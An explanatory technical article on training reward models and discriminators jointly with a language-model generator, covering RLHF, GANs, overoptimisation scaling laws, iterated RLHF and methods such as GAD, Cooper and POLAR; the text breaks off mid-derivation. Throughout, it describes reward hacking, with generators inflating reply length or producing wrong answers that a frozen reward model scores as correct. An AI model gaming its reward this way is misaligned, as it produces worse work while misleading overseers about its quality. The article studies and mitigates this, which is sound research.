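# Stability of jointly training generators, discriminators and reward models in language-model alignment

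## The parts of the training loop and how they affect one another

Joint training, or co-training, aligns a language model by training both the model that writes responses (the generator, or policy) and the model that scores them during the same run. In most alignment training, the scoring model is trained first and then frozen while the generator trains to raise its scores. In joint training, the scoring model keeps learning from the generator's latest responses, usually in alternation with the generator. Developers use joint training because a generator can exploit the errors of a frozen scorer, a failure known as reward hacking. But joint training is harder because each model's task keeps changing as the other learns. A run is stable if both models keep improving, or at least hold their gains, and unstable if they oscillate or if the generator collapses onto a few near-identical responses.

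### From imitation to learned rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. At each step it assigns a probability to every token on the list and draws one. Pretraining on web text teaches it to continue documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida and an act on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

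The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model (reference responses, or demonstrations), and adjust the generator's weights θ to make those responses more probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection. The method trains the generator token by token on text that someone else wrote. The generator gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes and no examples of what to avoid.

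In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, the published recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The reward model assigns a single number $r(x,y)$ to a response. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

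$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and if the scoring model keeps changing during a run, a response's score can drift without any change in quality.

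### Why text needs policy gradients

A scoring network can pass a gradient back to an image generator through the pixels, because a small change, such as slightly darkening a patch, can raise the score. This doesn't work for text because the generator samples discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. For example, raising the probability of "cat" from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change a sentence that has already been sampled, so the sentence's score has no useful derivative with respect to the generator's weights.

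Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating the probability of the response and treating the score as a plain number. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the average reward becomes an average that the developer can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

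In practice, the generator produces some responses, each receives a reward, and the update makes each response more or less probable in proportion to its reward. Because no gradient needs to flow back through $R$, the reward can come from a neural network or from a verifier, a program or rule that checks correctness, such as a set of unit tests.

Two additions make this usable on language models. A KL penalty charges the generator for moving away from a reference model, normally its own starting point:

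$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the generator and the reference model have the same output distribution, and it grows as the generator writes text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

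The other addition is a yardstick for what counts as a good reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath work, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and measures each reward against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

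$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $\rho_i$ is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The clip removes the incentive to change a response's probability further once it has moved by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even a negligible difference between responses into a full-sized update, which matters when a learned model supplies the rewards. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give the third response an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 give exactly the same advantages. The normalization also helps by removing drift in the level or scale of the scores.

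### Generative adversarial networks

The model for training a writer and a scorer together comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a sample, with a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real data. Both act on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

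The discriminator raises the value by giving real samples probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. The generator lowers it by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $D^*(x) = p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)/(p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$, the share of samples like $x$ that come from the data. According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the game reaches its optimum when the generated and real distributions match, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample. Training may not reach this optimum. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the convergence proof assumes updates made directly to the two functions, so it does not hold for real training, which updates the weights of neural networks.

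Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to sequential decisions with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy earns reward when a discriminator cannot tell its behaviour from an expert's. In 2017, SeqGAN used policy gradients to train a text generator against a discriminator. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) write that the approach then largely went out of fashion as large language models took over. They used it in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* to train a model that plays chords under a live melody.

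Its recent versions for language models borrow from RLHF as well. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the GAN formula with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the reference response $y_t$ as the preferred member of each pair:

$$\max_G \min_D\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\big)\right]$$

The discriminator lowers this loss by widening the gap between reference and generated responses, and the generator raises it by closing the gap. In this form, a discriminator is a reward model whose preference labels require no annotation, since the reference response always counts as the winner.

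### The feedback loop

A frozen reward model determines which responses the generator learns to write, but those responses cannot change the reward model. In joint training, the generator's responses become training data for the discriminator, so every generator update changes what the discriminator has to tell apart. Every discriminator update in turn changes the reward for the same text, because the discriminator's score is the generator's objective.

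The policy-gradient formula omits the generator's effect on the discriminator. It differentiates the probability of a response but treats the reward function as fixed, which is accurate within a single step, while the discriminator is unchanged, but not over many steps. When an update makes a response more common, that response also appears more often among the discriminator's examples of generated text, and later discriminator updates lower its score. Omitting this effect from the generator's update is one reason why alternating updates can cycle.

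The relative speed at which the generator and discriminator learn also affects stability. Wu and colleagues point out that the generator cannot improve its reward when the discriminator is too strong, and that constantly updating the discriminator destabilises optimisation by making the reward nonstationary. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) also describe this nonstationarity as a main difficulty in *Right in the Right Way*, a method for training on human demonstrations and a verifier together. They write that engineering effort reduced it in their runs but did not eliminate it.

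### Three arrangements

Joint training methods differ mainly in where the generator's reward comes from and what the scoring model learns from.

Some methods derive the whole reward from the discriminator. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator, or "judge", to output token A for a reference answer and token B for a generated one. The reward is the probability of A. The judge's input contains the prompt and the final answer but not the generator's reasoning, and responses in the wrong format earn zero reward and are left out of the judge's training batch, so that stray reasoning text cannot reveal which answers were generated. Chi and colleagues start the discriminator as a copy of the generator, add an output layer that produces one number, and use that number directly as the reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by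 Imitating Humans* (2026) compares responses using a fixed set of features chosen by the developer, and its reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability. It refits the discriminator on recent responses and uses a KL penalty to limit how much the generator changes. All three methods learn what a good answer looks like only from reference responses.

**A discriminator works alongside another signal.** The partner may be a verifier, a separate reward model, or a preference loss that trains the generator directly on preferred and rejected responses. Damani and colleagues multiply, where $y^*$ is the reference response and the first factor is 1 if the verifier accepts $y$ and 0 if it does not:

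$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\cdot D(x,y)$$

Wu and colleagues instead add an adversarial term, $-\log(1-D(y))$, to a reward for chords that fit the melody. Multiplying the two terms gives a wrong answer no reward, however human it looks, whereas adding them still rewards a response that does well on only one.

**A reward model or critic retrains against the generator.** The scoring model learns from labels of quality, which come from people or a verifier, rather than from labels of authorship. The simplest form is repeated RLHF. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the reward model trains the generator and further rounds of feedback improve the reward model. Bou and colleagues list methods that couple the two models more tightly, including PRIME, which co-trains a model that scores intermediate reasoning steps, and TANGO, which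 uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier of the reasoning process alongside the generator. Both depend on knowing whether the final answer was correct. This category also includes critics, which learn to point out faults that another model or a program then checks. Quality labels change the endpoint of training, because a reward model can keep ranking better responses above worse ones, whereas a discriminator has nothing left to learn once the generator is perfect.

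These distinctions are not strict. AIRL-S learns from reasoning traces filtered for correctness and adds a reward for correct outcomes. RARO uses a single model as both generator and discriminator.

### One prompt through one round

This example uses the multiplied reward of Damani and colleagues. The prompt asks for a fix to a Python function that averages a list but crashes when the list is empty. The reference is a human programmer's patch that adds one line at the top. The generator samples four responses, the unit tests run on each, and the discriminator scores how much each looks like a human patch. The scores below are invented.

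| Response | Tests | Discriminator | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if tests were the only reward | Advantage if the discriminator were the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix, correct | pass | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.63 | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| Full rewrite, correct | pass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.79 |
| Small fix, wrong | fail | 0.8 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.00 | +1.31 |
| Full rewrite, wrong | fail | 0.1 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.00 | −1.14 |

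With the combined reward, GRPO makes the small correct fix more probable, neither reinforces nor suppresses the correct rewrite, and makes both failing patches less probable. With only the tests as reward, it would reinforce the rewrite as strongly as the small fix, and with only the discriminator, it would most strongly reinforce a patch that does not work.

The next step updates the discriminator. It trains on the human patch and, as generated examples, only the two correct responses, since a wrong answer earns zero reward whatever its score. Suppose the discriminator gave the human patch 0.7. Its loss is $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ on the human patch, $-\log(1-0.6) = 0.92$ on the small fix and $-\log(1-0.2) = 0.22$ on the rewrite. The small fix has the largest loss and so gets the strongest correction, just after the generator's update made that response more probable.

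Suppose the generator always writes its guard as `if len(xs) == 0`, while the human programmers mostly write `if not xs`. Over the next updates the discriminator learns to detect this habit, and its score for the small correct fix drops from 0.6 to 0.2. If the generator now samples the same four responses, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as the tests alone would have produced. Training will not push the generator towards small fixes again until the generator starts writing its guards differently.

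## Reward hacking with a frozen reward model, and what updating it changes

A frozen reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, which usually comes from the generator before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the generator's responses drift away from the ones that people compared. After enough updates, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything it trained on, where no labels have corrected its mistakes, and it scores some responses too high. Policy-gradient training makes high-scoring responses more common whatever the reason for the score, so it steers the generator towards responses that the reward model overestimates.

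Writing longer replies is a familiar form of reward hacking. Suppose annotators compared replies of 100 to 300 words and mostly preferred the fuller one. A reward model can fit those choices with a rule that longer is better, which is nearly right over that range. But no annotator compared a 300-word reply with a rambling 1,500-word one, so the data don't show where the rule fails, and a generator can raise its score just by writing more.

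### The overoptimisation curve

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, but quality as people would rate it improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the same problem outside machine learning.

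Tracing the decline requires both the proxy reward, which the generator trains on, and the gold reward, which represents what people want. Human labels are too expensive to collect throughout a run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. The generator then trained against a proxy while the gold model scored its responses.

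They expressed the gold reward as a function of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the fitted curves are:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

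The gold reward starts at zero by definition. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ the losses as distance grows, and both differ by method. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a gain of 1 when $d=2$ and returns to zero at $d=4$. A distance of 2 is a KL divergence of 4 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

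Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The proxy score kept rising roughly in line with $d$ after the gold reward began to fall, so a developer who watches only the training reward can't see the gold reward fall.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A KL penalty halted the generator earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would have done, and did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also found, unexpectedly, that a generator with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

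Some of the gap between proxy and gold comes from plain noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both have normal distributions, then picking responses for a high proxy score $\hat{x}$ also picks for lucky noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

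If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward only 2 points above average. A higher proxy score still means a better response on average, so this kind of noise can flatten the gold curve but can't turn it downwards. The measured curves do turn downwards, so the proxies must have another kind of error. Errors that grow as the generator leaves the training data, as in the length example, would cause this downturn.

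### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the possible responses as a large pool in which each has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain over the starting generator obeys

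$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ part is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues had seen early in their curves. The $M$ part comes from counting the responses that the data covers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about the remaining responses, so their expected reward is the average. No method can do better than finding the best of the $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

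Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the possible gain only slowly. A thousand relevant responses allow a gain of at most about $3.7\sigma$, and a million allow about $5.3\sigma$. With a thousand relevant responses, a KL budget beyond about 7 nats cannot increase the gain and risks overoptimisation. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation ($R^2$).

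The theorem of Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about the rewards. Joint training violates this assumption when it retrains the reward model on responses from a partly optimised generator, because earlier labels have already steered the generator towards those responses. The bound therefore applies to what a developer can get from one batch of comparisons collected in advance, but not, as it stands, to a reward model that keeps getting new ones.

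### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

The obvious fix is iterated RLHF, which retrains the reward model between rounds on the generator's new responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing RLHF methods. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter generator answered 1,000 instructions. A gold model of 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of these answers, and a fresh reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on the labels. The generator was then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, a policy-gradient method that GRPO adapts.

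In the first round the gold score collapsed once the generator had moved about 200 nats from its start, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, with the generator reset to its supervised checkpoint each time, it stayed positive at those distances. (Two hundred nats is not as extreme as it looks beside the 10 nats of best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to get the same effect.)

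Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the larger dataset. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first-round model, so the amount of data can't explain that result. The new comparisons helped because they covered the kind of text an optimised generator writes, which is the basic argument for joint training.

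Resetting the generator to the supervised checkpoint at the start of every round was the most robust choice, but it discarded the earlier optimisation. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's generator, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with mean gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the generator's output had become too uniform for further training to find anything better. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better and gave steady improvement, but it did not restore runs that had overoptimised badly.

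Joint training normally continues from the current generator, the arrangement that failed here. But Wolf and colleagues let the generator run for 6,000 steps before correcting the reward model, whereas a joint run corrects it every step or every few steps. If a hack is hard to remove once the generator has learned it, the reward model has to be corrected before the hack is established.

Even the best arrangement left some overoptimisation after four rounds, and the gains began to level off after three. With 70-million-parameter models, combining the reward models of earlier rounds by averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the latest one. At 160 million parameters, averaging scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data. The models were tiny and the annotators simulated, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems, though the mechanism doesn't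 obviously depend on size.

### Updating the discriminator at every step

Chi and colleagues tested the step-by-step version in knowledge distillation, where a smaller model (the student) learns from the replies of a stronger one (the teacher). Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and outsiders can see only its text output. The usual way to learn from such a teacher is sequence-level distillation (SeqKD), which is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies.

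In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student trains with GRPO on the discriminator's scores for eight replies to each prompt. The discriminator then trains on the same eight replies, each paired with the teacher's reply. Training made three passes over 200,000 prompts, in about 2,400 steps. The first pass was a warm-up for both models. Skipping the warm-up for either model, or replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a cross-entropy loss, lowered the student's evaluation scores.

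The frozen version began with the same single pass of supervised training. Chi and colleagues then trained a discriminator for two passes on the fixed student's replies, froze the discriminator, and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps the student was hacking the reward with replies of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the set-up's limit of 1,536. The teacher's replies averaged 329 tokens on the test prompts. When the discriminator kept updating, Chi and colleagues did not see this runaway growth in reply length.

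The feedback loop explains the difference. The frozen discriminator was trained when the student wrote at roughly the teacher's length, so its training data contained few or no 1,300-token replies labelled as the student's. An updating discriminator trains on such replies as soon as the student begins to write them. In GAD they are labelled "student", so excessive length becomes an easy sign of a student reply and is no longer rewarded.

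Chi and colleagues describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps. The training set-up implies that the adversarial phase lasted about 1,600 of those steps and the warm-up accounted for the rest. That is still about five times as long as training stayed stable with the frozen discriminator. The table gives the main results on 500 held-out chat prompts from LMSYS-Chat. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and scored the replies against it. The teacher scored 51.7.

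| Student | Score before | SeqKD | GAD | Mean tokens, SeqKD | Mean tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SeqKD by 0.5 to 1.6 points here and generalized better to prompts from other datasets. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, SeqKD lowered the 14B Qwen model's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. In nearly all the comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's replies more than half the time.

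The length columns are a reason for some caution, because GAD's replies were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. The updated discriminator curbed the drift towards longer replies but didn't end it. Chi and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those whose replies were of acceptable length. That is a sensible way to produce a good model, but the reported scores can't show whether replies grew longer in the other checkpoints. If GPT-4o or the annotators favour longer replies, as reward models often do, part of GAD's margin over SeqKD may also come from length. These concerns don't affect the comparison with the frozen discriminator, where the difference in behaviour was very large.

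### Correcting a reward model with outside labels

In mathematics, a reward model can learn from labels of whether a response is correct rather than who wrote it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen and an updated model of this kind. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes in the question, the reference answer and the generator's response. VerifyRM was trained on 58,700 responses that a rule-based checker and a language model had labelled the same way. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of responses with known correctness, its accuracy was 89.42%, against 79.93% for the checker alone and 84.38% for the best competing verifier.

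The reward model was 89% accurate on a benchmark of existing responses, which is good by the usual standard, but the generator still learned to exploit it when it was frozen. Near step 120, the training reward jumped to almost 1.0, as if nearly every answer were correct. At the same point, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%, and it ended the run at 29.70%. When the reward model kept updating, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. High benchmark accuracy gave little protection because such a benchmark cannot contain the responses a generator will find by searching for high scores.

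The updates need labels that the generator cannot influence. Hong and colleagues took them from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer. On VerifyBench, most of its errors were rejections of correct responses. It accepted 360 responses, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the benchmark's 549 correct responses and rejected the other 204, mostly because it could not parse answers in unusual formats.

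Cooper therefore builds its training pairs from responses the checker accepted. At each step, it picks one accepted response from the generator for each question. A separate language model rewrites this response to end in a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker still accepts the result. The reward model then trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the original above the altered copy. If a question yields no valid pair, the update skips it. Cooper doesn't use the rejected responses as wrong examples because many of them are correct. On VerifyBench, 204 of the checker's 738 rejections (28%) were correct answers.

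With this design, VerifyRM never trains on the wrong answers that exploit it, a consequence Hong and colleagues do not discuss. If the generator finds a kind of wrong answer that VerifyRM scores highly, the checker keeps it from becoming a positive example, and it doesn't become a negative one because the negatives are all altered copies of correct responses. Cooper's updates keep training VerifyRM to tell right from wrong answers in the generator's current style but, unlike GAD's, don't include the exploit itself. In the experiment, these updates were enough to prevent the collapse, though the results don't show how they stopped the particular hack. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7% during training.

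Hong and colleagues trained two generators and reported their accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are below. The last column gives the average, recomputed from the five scores.

| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Printed average | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.93 | 54.57 |
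| Checker alone | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 | 57.48 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 38.91 | 29.17 |
| Cooper | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 | 58.02 |

The printed average for the frozen model is wrong by almost ten points. Hong and colleagues report a 16% relative fall in accuracy, but a fall from 54.93 to 38.91 is 16 percentage points. On the recomputed averages, the model lost about 25 points, nearly half of its original accuracy, which strengthens their case against freezing. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also fell, from 38.50 to 24.80, and its printed averages are correct.

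Cooper's average was much closer to the checker's, 0.54 points higher on Qwen and 0.50 points higher on Llama. On MATH500, the half-point gain on Qwen amounts to two or three problems out of 500, and on OlympiadBench Cooper was slightly behind. When Hong and colleagues rounded Cooper's reward to 0 or 1, to match the checker's, its margin shrank to 0.38 points. Without repeated training runs, differences of this size are hard to tell from luck. The run was also short, at about 195 steps for ten passes over 10,000 problems in batches of 512, if the batch size counts problems.

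Cooper is good evidence that updating a learned reward model can keep it from collapsing. It is weak evidence that a developer with a reliable checker needs a learned reward model, because the checker alone never collapsed and got nearly the same accuracy. The method would be more useful where a checker can confirm only some of the good answers, though Hong and colleagues list the need for such a checker among its limitations.

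### Keeping the reward model frozen but training it better

Both frozen models that failed had narrow training. GAD's frozen discriminator had learned from a single student, and VerifyRM from 58,700 mathematics responses. A rival approach, which includes POLAR from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the reward model frozen and focuses on training it beforehand.

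POLAR starts from an idea close to GAD's. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and its score should be high when the reference and the candidate look like the work of the same model. For pre-training, Dou and colleagues took a prompt $p$, sampled two responses $A_1$ and $A_2$ from one language model and one response $B_1$ from another, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

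This stage needs no human labels, so the dataset can be very large. It contained 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 models and training checkpoints. A short second stage used 150,000 prompts, each with three responses ranked by human annotators, to teach the model which differences people care about. During reinforcement learning, the finished reward model compared each of the generator's responses with a reference response from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

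In effect, this is a discriminator trained on outputs from many generators before the run, whereas GAD's discriminator is trained on one generator's outputs during the run. The results are strong. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks, from general chat to coding and mathematics, after PPO training. The middle column is for WorldPM-72B, the best of the five conventional reward models compared and about ten times POLAR's size.

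| Generator | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 70.47 |

Training against some of the weaker frozen reward models made the policy worse at some tasks. InternLM2-Reward-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on general tasks from 15.59 to 25.37 but cut its coding score from 70.69 to 59.24. POLAR-7B lowered neither score. The reference responses alone don't explain POLAR-7B's results, since supervised fine-tuning on the same references left InternLM3-8B at its starting score of 56.44. Pre-training the reward model also helped. InternLM3-8B reached 63.18 with the pre-trained 7B reward model, 60.76 without the pre-training, and 59.73 with neither pre-training nor references.

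These runs made one pass over 1.25 million prompts in batches of 1,024, or roughly 1,200 rounds of sampling. GAD's frozen discriminator failed after about 300 steps, so POLAR's breadth seems to have helped it last much longer, although the two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Final benchmark scores also do not show whether the gold reward had already peaked. On Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold reward still peaks with a better reward model, but later and at a higher value.

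An example from Dou and colleagues hints at where POLAR might be open to exploitation. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the one-sentence reference answer is three. A word-for-word copy of the reference scores 0.690, a response that counts the letters correctly and then gives the right answer scores −6.476, and a one-sentence wrong answer scores −9.523. The ranking is right, but the correct answer with its working shown scores closer to the wrong answer than to the copy, so a generator under long optimisation would have a strong incentive to match the reference's form as well as its content.

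POLAR also shifts compute to pre-training. Pre-training the 7B model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, about 160,000 GPU-hours, whereas Chi and colleagues distilled their 14B student in about 480 GPU-hours on a slightly different chip. Unlike a GAD discriminator, the POLAR model can be reused across many generators and tasks, so a developer with many models to train might well use less compute overall with POLAR. Both methods need a reference response for every training prompt.

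It is still unclear whether a model like POLAR would benefit from updates during the run. Chi et al. and Hong et al. measured the benefit of updating narrowly trained reward models, where updates could help most, and Dou et al. kept theirs fixed throughout.

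## Why alternating updates can cycle instead of converging

A discriminator that keeps learning can correct the generator's latest exploit, but it also removes the fixed target of ordinary training. With a frozen reward model, every small enough uphill step raises the same score, so a run tends to settle, even if only on a reward hack. When both models learn, each can take steps that improve its own objective while the pair cycles instead of converging. Cycles are perhaps the most prominent failure of GAN training, according to *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020), and Damani and colleagues list mode cycling and discriminator forgetting among the common failures of adversarial optimisation.

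### A game with two numbers

Let $x$ measure how much the generator overuses a feature compared with the reference responses. The feature here is length, so replies are too long when $x$ is positive and too short when it is negative. Let $y$ be the weight that the discriminator puts against length. Length is a realistic choice. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the scores of a frozen discriminator fitted on length and topic features correlated with length at 0.92 or more. The generator's updates lower the product of the two numbers and the discriminator's updates raise it:

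$$\min_x \max_y\; xy$$

The gradient for $x$ is $y$ and the gradient for $y$ is $x$, so each player's gradient depends only on the other player's parameter. Both gradients are zero only at $(0,0)$, where the lengths match and the discriminator ignores length.

If training starts at $(1,0)$, replies are too long and the discriminator's weight on length, $y$, is zero. The discriminator raises $y$, and the generator shortens its replies. When they reach the right length, $y$ is near its peak, so the generator keeps shortening them and they become too short. The discriminator then lowers $y$ until it favours long replies, and the generator lengthens them again. Reply length has also oscillated in real joint training.

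What happens over many laps depends on the order of the updates. Simultaneous updates compute both changes from the old position, using a step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

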